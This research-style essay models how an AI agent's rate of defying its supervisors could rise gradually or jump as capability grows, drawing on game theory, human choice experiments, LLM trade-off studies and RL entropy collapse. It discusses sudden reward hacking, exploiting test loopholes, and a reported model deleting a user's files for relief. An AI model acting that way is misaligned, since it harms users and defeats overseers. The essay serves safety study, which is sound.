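Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, showed that the objective can fail to be differentiable even when the physics, rewards and policy are all continuous. In a chaotic system, such as a double pendulum, the effect of a tiny change in the controls grows at every step. This can make the objective non-differentiable if the effect grows faster than discounting shrinks later rewards. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough.

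Adding noise to the actions smooths the objective, because each point becomes an average over nearby actions. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) proved in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* that normally distributed noise smooths values as heat spreads through a material, evening out the finest detail first. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to stand, using noise with standard deviations of 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and five random seeds for each. Training went well at 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.005 the objective was still too jagged, and at 5 the noise had smoothed away the solution.

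A very narrow optimum can disappear when the objective is averaged over nearby actions. In the same paper, a simulated drone with two propellers had to apply equal thrust to both or flip over. Wang and colleagues started training from the best possible policy, but performance fell after one round of updates and never recovered, because averaging had flattened the narrow peak in the objective.

None of this makes the agent's behavior change gradually as payoffs change. Suppose an agent aims at a point on a line, and noise moves its shot a little to either side. One wide target is worth 50 points, and another of the same width, some distance away, is worth 100c. With the noise, the expected score varies smoothly with the aim and has a peak at each target. As c rises past 0.5, the second peak becomes the higher one, and the best aim jumps from the first target to the second. This kind of noise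 spreads the agent's choices around a single aim, whereas softmax would divide them between the two targets. An agent that improves its aim in small steps might not switch at c = 0.5, because it would first have to pass through aims with lower expected scores.

Changing the amount of noise can also cause a jump. Suppose one target is worth 100 points but extends only 0.01 to either side of its center, while the other is worth 50 and extends 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, aiming at the narrow target earns 16 points on average and aiming at the wide one earns 50. At 0.005, the narrow target earns 95 and the wide one still earns 50. The best aim switches from the wide target to the narrow one when the standard deviation falls below about 0.015. A developer who slowly reduced the noise, expecting the agent to aim at the same target more precisely, could find that it switched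 targets.

### Options the agent never considers

Softmax gives every option, however bad, some probability, but a person choosing lunch never thinks of most restaurants in the city. Economists study limited attention with models of rational inattention, in which an agent decides how much effort to spend learning about its options. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out the standard version for choices among a few options in 2015. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and John Leahy later derived the conditions under which such an agent ignores an option completely.

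In the comply/defy example, let c now be the share of situations in which defiance would succeed. The agent can study a situation before it acts, at a cost of κ points for each unit by which it reduces its uncertainty, measured as entropy. Its best policy then has a familiar form. In any given situation, the odds of defying are

q/(1 − q) · exp(Δ/κ),

where Δ is +50 if defiance would succeed and −50 if it would fail, and q is the agent's overall rate of defying. This is the KL formula with the agent's own average behavior in place of the reference model. The important difference is that the agent also chooses q, and the best q can be exactly zero.

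An agent that never defies should start defying only if the average of exp(Δ/κ) over all situations is more than 1, which means c > 1/(1 + exp(50/κ)). Above that threshold, q rises linearly with c until it reaches 1.

| Cost of attention κ | Never defies below | Always defies above | Switch width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | c = 0.12 | c = 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 100 | c = 0.38 | c = 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 500 | c = 0.475 | c = 0.525 | 0.04 |

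The probability of defying therefore rises continuously from zero, with a sharp corner at the threshold but no jump. At κ = 25, the agent defies 1.4% of the time at c = 0.13 and 4% at c = 0.15. Below the threshold it never defies, so more testing at the same level of capability would not reveal any rare early cases. At c = 0.11, for example, this agent never defies, while a softmax agent with τ = 10 would defy 2% of the time.

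The table also shows that limiting the agent more can make the switch sharper. When the attention penalty κ is high, the agent barely looks at its situation and does whatever is better on average, so it acts almost like an argmax policy with a threshold at c = 0.5. When κ is low, it defies mostly in the situations where defiance would work, and its overall rate of defiance follows c. Raising κ therefore narrows the switch, whereas raising τ in a softmax policy widens it.

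Other attention costs can produce a true jump in behavior. Suppose the agent loses a flat 10 points whenever it considers defiance, but then knows whether defiance would succeed. Considering it gains 50 points in a share c of situations, so doing so is worthwhile only when c is above 0.2. Just below that point the agent never defies, and just above it the agent defies in 20% of situations. The model with entropy costs rules this out because its objective has a single best q that moves continuously with c, whereas a flat cost makes considering the option all or nothing. Real agents probably face both kinds of cost. A flat cost seems closer to starting a separate search or opening a new tool to find an option, and a gradual cost seems closer to reading the same evidence more or less carefully.

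### When each agent's payoff depends on the others

An agent may find defiance more attractive when others are defying too, perhaps because supervisors can't deal with everyone at once. In a large group of identical softmax agents, let p be the share who defy. Defying is worth h points more than complying if nobody else defies, and this gap grows by J points as p goes from 0 to 1. The group is in equilibrium when

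p = σ((h + Jp)/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so that each agent's softmax response to p reproduces p.

When p is low, a small rise in defiance makes defiance more attractive, which raises p further. If each extra defiant agent leads to less than one more, the process dies out and the group settles at a single value of p. The right-hand side changes with p at a rate of Jp(1 − p)/τ, which is never more than J/(4τ). There can be several equilibria only if this rate exceeds 1 for some p, which requires J > 4τ.

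Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derived this condition for two agents that learn the values of their actions by trial and choose by softmax. They showed that three equilibria exist only if J/τ is above 4 and h/τ lies between two bounds. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so the agents end up at either the low or the high one.

The gap h is 100c − 50, as usual, τ is 10, and J is 60. The table compares a single agent with a group that starts with little defiance and follows the low equilibrium as capability rises.

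| c | One agent alone defies | Share of the group that defies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| 0.24 | 6.9% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 96% |

At c ≈ 0.2415 the low equilibrium disappears, and the group moves from 21% defiance to 96%, even though every agent still follows a smooth softmax curve with a fixed temperature. Tests on a single agent over the same range would show defiance rising slowly from 6.9% to 7.6%, so they would not reveal the jump.

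The jump is also hard to reverse. If c falls back to 0.20, where 7% of the group defied before the jump, 93% still defy. The high equilibrium disappears only when c falls below about 0.16. Two groups with the same abilities, payoffs and temperature can behave very differently because of their histories.

A positive J that is too small to cause a jump still narrows the group's switch. The switch width is (4.4τ − 0.8J)/k, where k is the rise in the value gap per unit of capability. At τ = 10, the width is 0.44 with J = 0 and 0.20 with J = 30. A negative J widens the switch. J is negative if, for example, supervisors become stricter as more agents defy, so that each defiant agent discourages the others. Even perfect maximizers then change gradually as a group. With J = −20 and no randomness, the share who defy rises steadily from 0 to 1 as c goes from 0.5 to 0.7.

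The equation applies to large groups, in which p hardly fluctuates. In a group of ten, a few chance defections could trigger the jump before c reached 0.24. Different groups would jump at different values of c, so the average over many groups would look smoother than any single group's behavior.

### More randomness can cause a jump

Raising the temperature until J > 4τ no longer holds prevents the group from jumping as payoffs change, because only one equilibrium is left. But the rise in temperature may itself cause a jump before the other equilibria disappear.

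*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) studies this in the Stag Hunt game. Two hunters each get 3 points if both hunt the stag. If only one does, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 2 points for a hare. If both hunt hares, each gets 1.5. Hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter is more than 60% likely to do the same, so when both hunt the stag or both hunt hares, neither hunter gains by switching alone. In the notation above, p is the chance that the other hunts the stag, h is −1.5 and J is 2.5.

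Suppose that both hunters start out going for the stag, and their shared temperature slowly rises while the payoffs stay fixed. At τ = 0.35, each still hunts the stag 88% of the time. This falls to 82% at about τ = 0.363, where the cooperative equilibrium disappears. At τ = 0.37, each hunts the stag only 2% of the time.

When the randomness was reduced to zero in the simulations, the hunters kept hunting hares for half the original payoff instead of going back to the stag. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that in some games a temporary period of randomness can multiply or divide the agents' final payoffs by any factor, even if only one agent becomes more random. When the agents prefer different outcomes, the result depends on when and how much each explores.

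Randomness can create stable behavior that perfect maximizers would never settle into. Kianercy and Galstyan found games that have only one equilibrium under exact maximization but gain others at intermediate temperatures. The extra equilibria disappear when both agents' temperatures are low enough or high enough, and they don't occur if the two temperatures are equal.

A jump caused by randomness can also be useful. In *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020) considered investors stuck with a wasteful technology because everyone else uses it. A planner who can't favor the better technology directly could tax the returns on both at the same rate. This shrinks all payoffs, which for softmax agents has the same effect as raising the temperature. In their example, the wasteful technology's share of investment falls from 69% just before the critical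 tax rate to 15% just after it. The planner can then abolish the tax, and the investors move the rest of the way to the better technology on their own. Leonardos and colleagues proved that the method still works when there are limited disturbances to the investors' behavior and when the benefits of using what others use are stronger. But the proofs concern idealized learners. To use the method on real agents, a planner would first have to estimate how strongly they influence one another and how random their choices are.

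## Choice experiments that vary the payoff, with people and language models

The formulas so far take an agent's temperature as given. To estimate it, an experimenter has to change a payoff in small steps, offer the same choice many times at each step, and count how often the agent takes each option. Psychologists and economists have done this with people since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have recently begun doing it with language models.

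### Gambling for small change

In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published an experiment in which fewer than twenty people, all Harvard undergraduates or Massachusetts National Guardsmen, chose whether to accept bets. In each bet, a player could risk five cents against a known hand of poker dice for a chance to win a larger sum. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize and offered each bet repeatedly over many sessions.

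The players' acceptance rates rose gradually with the size of the prize, in a rough S shape, whereas a maximizer with fixed tastes would decline every prize below some amount and accept every prize above it. One student nearly always refused a prize of 7 cents and nearly always accepted 16 cents, and his acceptance rate passed one half between 10 and 11 cents.

This curve comes from one person facing the same bets repeatedly, so it can't be an average over people with different thresholds. It could still be an average over time. If the student had a sharp threshold that drifted between 8 and 14 cents with his mood or recent luck, his acceptance rate would also rise gradually. But unlike softmax noise, a slowly drifting threshold would produce runs of consistent choices within a session.

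### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a sum of money between fixed limits. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and then the player who claimed more pays an amount R to the player who claimed less. A player who claims one cent less than the other, instead of matching the claim, gains R minus one cent, so each player wants to undercut the other. For every R above one cent, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone) is for both to claim the minimum.

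Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students play this game once with R = 5 cents and once with R = 180 cents, with claims between 180 and 300 cents. The Nash prediction was a claim of 180 in both cases. At R = 180, nearly 80% claimed the minimum, and the average claim was 201. At R = 5, about 80% claimed the maximum or close to it, and the average was 280.

Quantal response explains the difference by how much a mistake costs. If the other player claims 300, claiming 299 instead of 300 gains 4 cents at R = 5 and 179 cents at R = 180. If the other player claims 180, claiming 300 instead of 180 costs 5 cents at R = 5 and 180 cents at R = 180. High claims therefore lose little at R = 5, and once each player expects the other to claim high, they are close to the best response.

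Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999) had already varied R more finely, using six values from 5 to 80 cents. Claims could range from 80 to 200 cents, and each of the six sessions had about ten students. By the last rounds, average claims were close to the maximum at the lowest values of R and close to the minimum at the highest. A quantal response model with a single temperature of about 8 cents described all six treatments reasonably well. In the model at that temperature, a player whose rival is sure to claim 200 is about 1.6 times as likely to undercut by a cent as to match the claim when R = 5, and more than 10,000 times as likely when R = 80.

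These results are strong evidence that people respond to the size of a value gap and not only to its sign. They are weaker evidence about how abruptly any one person switches, because no group saw more than two values of R and the curve comes from comparing different groups.

### Does the randomness shrink as stakes grow?

If people kept a fixed temperature as payoffs grew, the range over which they switch from one option to another would narrow in proportion, and smoothing would largely disappear from the decisions with the largest payoffs.

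If temperature is fixed, larger payoffs should move play toward the exact equilibrium. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this in 2000 by changing the size of the payoffs in simple two-player games. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, notes that their data showed no such sensitivity. If temperature instead rises in proportion to the payoffs, multiplying the payoffs in the comply/defy example by ten raises τ from 10 to 100 and leaves the switch width at 0.44.

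Other evidence suggests that temperature rises with the stakes, but more slowly. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. Higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, but it usually reduced the variance of behavior, as one would expect from this slower rise. Few laboratories can offer life-changing sums, so these experiments are a poor guide to very high stakes.

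### Does it shrink with experience?

McKelvey and Palfrey expected experience to make people more precise, because a player who has seen an action's results many times can estimate its value better. Compte examines what could prevent this. In a game, each player's best action depends on what the others do, and more precise players react more strongly to one another. If they react too strongly, behavior cycles instead of settling down, and past results no longer predict future ones well.

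Compte's model starts with players who choose completely at random and raises their precision in small steps. At each step the players repeatedly adjust to one another, and precision rises again only if their behavior settles. The process ends at the highest precision reached at which behavior still settles.

Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a prize of *a* points if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both choose by softmax and keep adjusting to each other's latest probabilities, their behavior settles only if the temperature τ is above *a*/2. The temperature must therefore exceed 5 for a prize of 10 points and 50 for a prize of 100. This threshold rises in proportion to the prize, and the players' behavior doesn't change, which matches the data from 2000.

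Compte applies the method to the traveler's dilemma and several other games in which people depart from the Nash prediction. The method reproduces most of the data without a fitted temperature. The result depends on how fast players adjust, and Compte acknowledges that players who adapted more gradually would stay stable at higher precision and end up closer to Nash equilibrium.

In the comply/defy example, the chance of success c doesn't depend on another player's reaction, so nothing in Compte's model would stop precision from rising. An agent that made the same decision thousands of times would become more like a maximizer, with a sharper switch at c = 0.5. If supervisors adapted to the agent's behavior, the barrier to higher precision could return and keep the agent's choices noisy. On this account, smoothing lasts longest where other players keep changing their behavior, and fades when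 an agent repeats a task in a stable environment.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) proved that the quantal response model can reproduce any pattern of choices in any game unless the theorist restricts the distribution of the random errors in each action's value. Without such a restriction, a good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

Suppose an agent defies 90% of the time at c = 0.1, where defying is worth 40 points less than complying. An error in the value gap could explain this even if it averages zero. For example, the error could be +50 points nine times in ten and −450 points one time in ten. Nine times in ten, it would turn the 40-point disadvantage into a 10-point advantage, and the agent would defy.

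Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied in 2005, when the critique was still a working paper, by adding restrictions. They defined regular quantal response, in which an action's probability changes continuously with payoffs, rises with the action's own payoff, and is always higher than the probability of any worse action. Softmax meets all three conditions, but the agent in the example does not, because it usually takes the worse action.

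Another remedy, which Haile and colleagues discuss, is to keep the error distribution fixed while payoffs change. The strange error distribution in the example would then make the agent defy 90% of the time at every c above zero, and also measuring a rate of 30% at c = 0.4 would refute it. Varying the payoffs is therefore more informative than finding a close fit at a single set of payoffs.

This remedy conflicts with the finding on stakes, since the errors apparently changed when McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber varied the size of the payoffs. A theorist can restore the fit by estimating a new temperature for each game, but then the model no longer predicts how wide the switch will be at untested stakes. The weaker prediction that people take better actions more often and respond continuously to payoffs still stands. It supports smoothing in general, but a developer can't use it to estimate how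 much warning to expect.

### Points against stipulated pain

It is easy to repeat a choice with a language model, because the model doesn't remember earlier trials when each one starts a new conversation. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted a design from animal research. In one such study, hermit crabs abandoned a good shell when an electric shock reached 17.7 volts on average, and a poor shell at 15 volts.

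In the language-model version, the model is told to maximize its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain" at a stated level from 1 to 10. The pain is only described in the prompt, and Keeling and colleagues don't treat the choices as proof that a model feels anything. They ran nine models 50 times at each level, with a sampling temperature of 1. When the prompt didn't mention pain, all nine picked 3 every time.

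The table shows how often three of the models picked 3, as a percentage of runs, and the average of those three percentages.

| Pain level | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 98 | 56 |
| 4 | 0 | 22 | 100 | 41 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 86 | 31 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 35 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
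| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost completely between levels 2 and 4. Keeling and colleagues' fitted logistic curves imply switch widths of about 1.6 levels for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.7 for GPT-4o and 3.0 for Command R+. A developer who tested Claude only at levels 1 and 2 would not have seen it refuse the points once in 100 runs.

When option 2 offered pleasure instead, GPT-4o shifted more gradually, picking it in 4% of runs at level 4, 60% at level 5, 68% at level 6 and 96% at level 7. Command R+ was erratic, picking the pleasure option in 58% of runs at level 1 and 24% at level 2, then rising unevenly to 100% at level 10. When the pain was described in words, Command R+ avoided "very intense" and "extremely intense" pain but chose the points again when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that some models misread how the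 words rank in intensity.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 always picked 3 when the prompt didn't mention pain, but avoided pain at every level when it did. Their behavior therefore flipped completely between no pain and the mildest pain, though their curves look flat across the pain levels. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output may explain this. Claude 3 Opus also avoided pain at every level of the numerical scale. On the verbal scale it sometimes refused to play, in 38 of 50 runs for "extremely intense" pain but only 4 of 50 for "excruciating" pain.

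The slope of the curve in these experiments depends both on the temperature τ and on how much each further level of pain counts against an option in the model's choice, so a steep curve isn't enough to establish a low temperature. To separate the two, an experimenter would also have to vary the points, which Keeling and colleagues kept fixed.

### Newer versions of the pain experiment

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, reran the game on Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, again with 50 samples per level. The model almost always avoided pain, whether the prompt gave the level as a number or in words. It often chose pleasure, though how often varied somewhat with the format.

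They also examined the scores the network gives the digits 2 and 3 before one of them is sampled. They computed the average difference between the network's internal activity on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts. When they added varying amounts of this difference to the network's activity while it was choosing, the gap between the two scores shifted by varying amounts. Such interventions can push a network into states it would never reach by itself, so they don't establish how the scores respond to ordinary prompts.

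Still, scores can reveal changes that counting choices would miss. If the log-odds of avoiding pain fell from 12 to 8, the model would still avoid it in more than 99.9% of runs, so 50 samples would almost certainly look the same before and after. A developer with access to the scores could see the change long before the first unusual choice, at least when a single token determines the whole decision.

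*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain with consequences more specific to AI. Picking 3 could lead to reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. In another version, picking 2 earned free time. The study tested eight models at 11 levels of each consequence, including level 0, with 50 runs per level.

In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, the level had a statistically significant effect on the choice, and in 15 the fitted curve crossed 50% within the scale. Only five combinations met the paper's standard for a coherent preference, while 22 had unstable transitions. The crossing points come from logistic curves, which can only rise or fall smoothly, so they don't imply that the underlying choices changed in an orderly way. For most of these combinations, neither a clean threshold nor a smooth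 quantal response describes the choices well.

### Multiplying every payoff

Other experiments change the size of the payoffs without changing which action is best. They test whether an agent's choices become less random as the stakes grow, but they can't show how it behaves when the best action changes.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play the Prisoner's Dilemma as suspects under interrogation, each with the goal of keeping its own penalties low. If both cooperated with each other, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other got 10. Defecting therefore saved 2 points against a cooperator and 4 against a defector. Each pair played ten rounds and was told in advance when the game would end.

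Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 10,000 games across five models and five languages. A softmax agent with a fixed temperature that considered only the current round would cooperate almost half the time at the smallest scale and almost never at the largest. If its temperature rose in proportion to the penalties, it would cooperate at the same rate at every scale.

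The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative at six of the ten scales.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.25 | ×1 | ×100 | ×1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 37 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 64 | 58 | 66 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 87 | 77 | 73 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 82 | 81 | 65 | 87 |
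| Average | 48 | 51 | 63 | 61 | 57 | 60 |

Neither prediction holds. Grok moved in the opposite direction from a fixed-temperature agent, with cooperation rising steeply at small scales and dipping at some larger ones. GPT also cooperated more at larger scales, though not steadily. Qwen's cooperation rate declined slightly, Gemini's moved irregularly, and Claude's changed little. All five rates varied more than chance would explain.

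The largest changes were at small scales, where the penalties appear as decimals such as 0.06. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process such numbers differently, but they list three other possible causes and can't separate the effects of the four. One of the other causes is that parts of the prompt, such as the interrogation story and an instruction to be "cooperative" or "selfish", stay the same while the numbers change. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite.

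These models are therefore sensitive to how a payoff is written, so one can't treat the numbers in a prompt as values to divide by a temperature. Several of the five are small, cheap models, and the version of Grok ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models might be more consistent. *More at Stake* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported consistent patterns across models and languages, but the later version found that models often move in opposite directions.

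*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) also found little regularity in how language models respond to payoffs. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The study tested ten models at different stakes, using a design from an earlier experiment with people. Only one model lowered its ultimatum offers steadily as the stakes rose. The other nine models' offers were stable or moved up and down. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, although the risk of rejection is a good reason to do so. Models that don't respond to that risk perhaps can't be expected to respond smoothly to the size of the sum.

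The payoffs in all of these experiments are imaginary, and the models' training may never have rewarded them for treating such numbers as real. The results are therefore better evidence of how models respond to descriptions of stakes than of what they would do with real power or money.

### What averages hide

In the table of pain levels, the three-model average falls from 90% to 10% over about four levels, while the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls that far over about one and a half. The average is smoother partly because Command R+ switches several levels later than the other two models. Claude does not give up points gradually as pain increases, although the average alone might suggest that language models do.

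Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the average cooperation rate varied by 15 percentage points across the ten scales, while the typical model's rate varied by 25. Running more games would make the average more precise but would not solve this problem.

The same problem occurs within a single model. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish, so its overall rate of 43.5%, though close to indifference, describes neither condition. About 60% of Grok's games consisted entirely of cooperation or entirely of defection. If Grok had chosen independently in every round at its overall cooperation rate of 71%, about 3% of games would have. The difference comes partly from mixing prompts and scales, and partly from the tendency of all five models to repeat their previous move.

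Even the order of the options can matter this much. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to imitate pain, then offered it relief if it deleted a user's files. The model deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the relief first and in 9.4% when the relief came second, so the average of about 38% doesn't describe its behavior under either prompt.

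The same difficulty arises with people. Compte's method failed on one version of a game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. It fit much better once Compte assumed that a fixed share of players ask for 20 without reasoning about the opponent. A mixture of two kinds of player therefore described the data better than noise in everyone's choices did.

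An experimenter can tell noise from a mixture by asking the same agent twice. Suppose 12% of choices are defiant at some level of capability. If every agent defies with a probability of 12%, about 1.4% will defy both times in two independent trials. If instead 12% of agents always defy and the rest never do, 12% will defy both times. Mosteller and Nogee's repeated bets could reveal this difference, which can't be detected by asking each person only once.

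With a language model, different prompts can correspond to different agents. Suppose the model always defies on 12% of prompts and never on the others. A developer who runs one randomly chosen prompt a thousand times has an 88% chance of seeing no defiance, while a developer who runs a thousand different prompts once each will see about 120 cases. Early warning here depends on how many different prompts the developer tests, and repeating the same one adds nothing.

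## How reinforcement learning reduces randomness

The choice experiments treated each agent's randomness as fixed, but training can change it. Much of language models' skill in mathematics, coding and tool use comes from reinforcement learning. If this training makes them almost deterministic, the gradual switch that softmax predicts turns back into a jump.

### Why the best policy is usually deterministic

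An agent that defies with probability p earns 100cp + 50(1 − p) points on average. This average is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 when c is below 0.5 and at p = 1 when c is above 0.5.

The same reasoning works in any finite Markov decision problem, which is a task with finitely many situations and actions, where the current situation and action determine the odds of what happens next. If a policy randomizes in some situation, the value of being there is a weighted average of the values of the possible actions, so it can't exceed the value of the best action. If the agent always takes the best action instead, it loses nothing there, and earlier situations that lead there become at least as valuable as before. Repeating this change until nothing improves produces a deterministic policy that does at least as well as the random one, so a random policy can tie for best but can't beat every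 deterministic policy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) mention this result in passing in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* and call it trivial.

The argument assumes that the agent can tell its situations apart and that the world doesn't react to its policy. The second assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always plays rock will soon lose to an opponent who notices.

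Adding an entropy bonus turns the straight line relating expected reward to p, the probability of defying, into a curve. The slope of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 6.9 at p = 0.001 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Suppose defying yields 5 points less reward than complying and τ = 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.001 lowers expected reward by 0.005 points but adds 0.0079 points of bonus, so the best policy defies with a small probability even though defying is worse. A KL penalty has the same effect when the reference policy gives both actions some probability.

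### A slow start and a fast finish

The optimum is only the endpoint of training. To follow the path, suppose that a network stores one score for each action and that a softmax at temperature 1 turns the two scores into probabilities. A policy gradient algorithm repeatedly moves each score in the direction that raises the average reward. That reward rises by p(1 − p)Δ per unit of the score for defying, and falls by the same amount per unit of the score for complying. The log-odds of defying are the difference between the scores, so they rise at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ. Since p rises by p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds,

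dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ,

where t is the number of updates times the learning rate. One factor of p appears because the agent learns about defying only when it tries it. The other appears because a change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is close to zero.

Integrating gives the time needed to go from p₀ to p₁:

t = (F(p₁) − F(p₀)) / (2Δ), with F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p.

The table follows an agent that starts at p = 0.001 with Δ = 1.

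| Training time | Probability of defying |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 0.17% |
| 300 | 0.25% |
| 400 | 0.49% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 600 | 99.4% |

The probability of defiance, p, takes 452 time units to rise from 0.1% to 1%, 47 to rise from 1% to 10%, and only 13 to rise from 10% to 90%. While p is small, 1/p falls at a nearly constant rate, so each tenfold rise takes about a tenth as long as the one before. A developer who saved the model every 100 units and ran 20 tests on each copy would most likely see no defiance up to t = 400. The agent would defy in about two of the 20 tests at t = 500 and in nearly all of them at t = 600. This rapid rise under a smooth learning rule is one possible explanation when reward hacking seems to appear suddenly during training.

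The curve is symmetric, so training is just as slow to eliminate a losing action. After the better action reaches 99%, the worse one takes another 452 units to fall from 1% to 0.1%.

How abrupt the rise looks depends on the algorithm. A natural policy gradient corrects for the flatness of softmax near zero, so the log-odds rise steadily at a rate of Δ. GRPO, which is widely used for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides each response's advantage (how much better it does than average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With two actions and large groups, Δ cancels out and the GRPO equation becomes dp/dt = 2(p(1 − p))^1.5, where p is the probability of the better action. Time units differ between rows of the next table, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

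| Update rule | From 0.1% to 1% | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, Δ = 1 | 452 | 47 | 13 |
| GRPO, large groups | 22 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Natural policy gradient, Δ = 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Because Δ cancels, GRPO can push a policy toward determinism even when the difference in reward is trivial. In the length-control example from *The Policy Cliff*, one correct answer earned 0.03 points more than another. If the rewards in the group varied in no other way, GRPO would reinforce the higher-scoring answer as strongly as if the difference were a full point.

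Stopping training early doesn't necessarily make the switch gradual across models either. Suppose a developer trains separate comply/defy agents at different values of c, each starting at p = 0.001 and trained for 50 time units of plain policy gradient. The agents defy 1% of the time at c = 0.59, 10% at c = 0.600, 90% at c = 0.603 and 99% at c = 0.61. The switch width is 0.0027, narrower than that of a softmax policy with τ = 0.1. Real networks share parameters between situations, so practice on one task can raise the probability of an act on another and shorten the slow early phase of learning. But the calculation shows that a random starting policy and a smooth learning rule are not enough to make the result gradual.

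### Entropy collapse in language models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how quickly randomness disappears in practice. They trained 11 base models (models trained only to predict text) on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. The models came from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families and had 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used four algorithms, including GRPO, and by default used no entropy bonus or KL penalty, which they describe as common practice.

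Entropy per token fell steeply in every run and then slowly approached zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve,

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for instance, accuracy would be 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero, where the model has no randomness left to trade. For the Qwen models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms produced the same curve.

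To explain the fall, they derived how one update changes the entropy of a softmax policy. The change is approximately

−η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a)A(a)),

where η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of action a, and A(a) is its advantage. Rewarding something the model already tends to do makes it more predictable, while rewarding something it rarely does makes it less so. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was highest on easy prompts. Entropy therefore fell largely because the answers the model already favored tended to be right.

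Reinforcing a rare act that pays off increases randomness at first. In the training example above, the entropy of the choice between complying and defying rises until p reaches 0.5, then falls. If a coding model discovered a loophole in its tests, its choice of whether to use the loophole could become more random while its average entropy kept falling. A developer who watched only the average would miss the increase.

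### What else drives the fall

In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe collapse as a self-reinforcing loop. As a model becomes more certain, it samples fewer of the unlikely tokens that could raise its entropy, so the next update makes the model even more certain. They also find that increases and decreases in entropy nearly balance in long responses. These would cancel on average if rewards were unrelated to the tokens the model chose.

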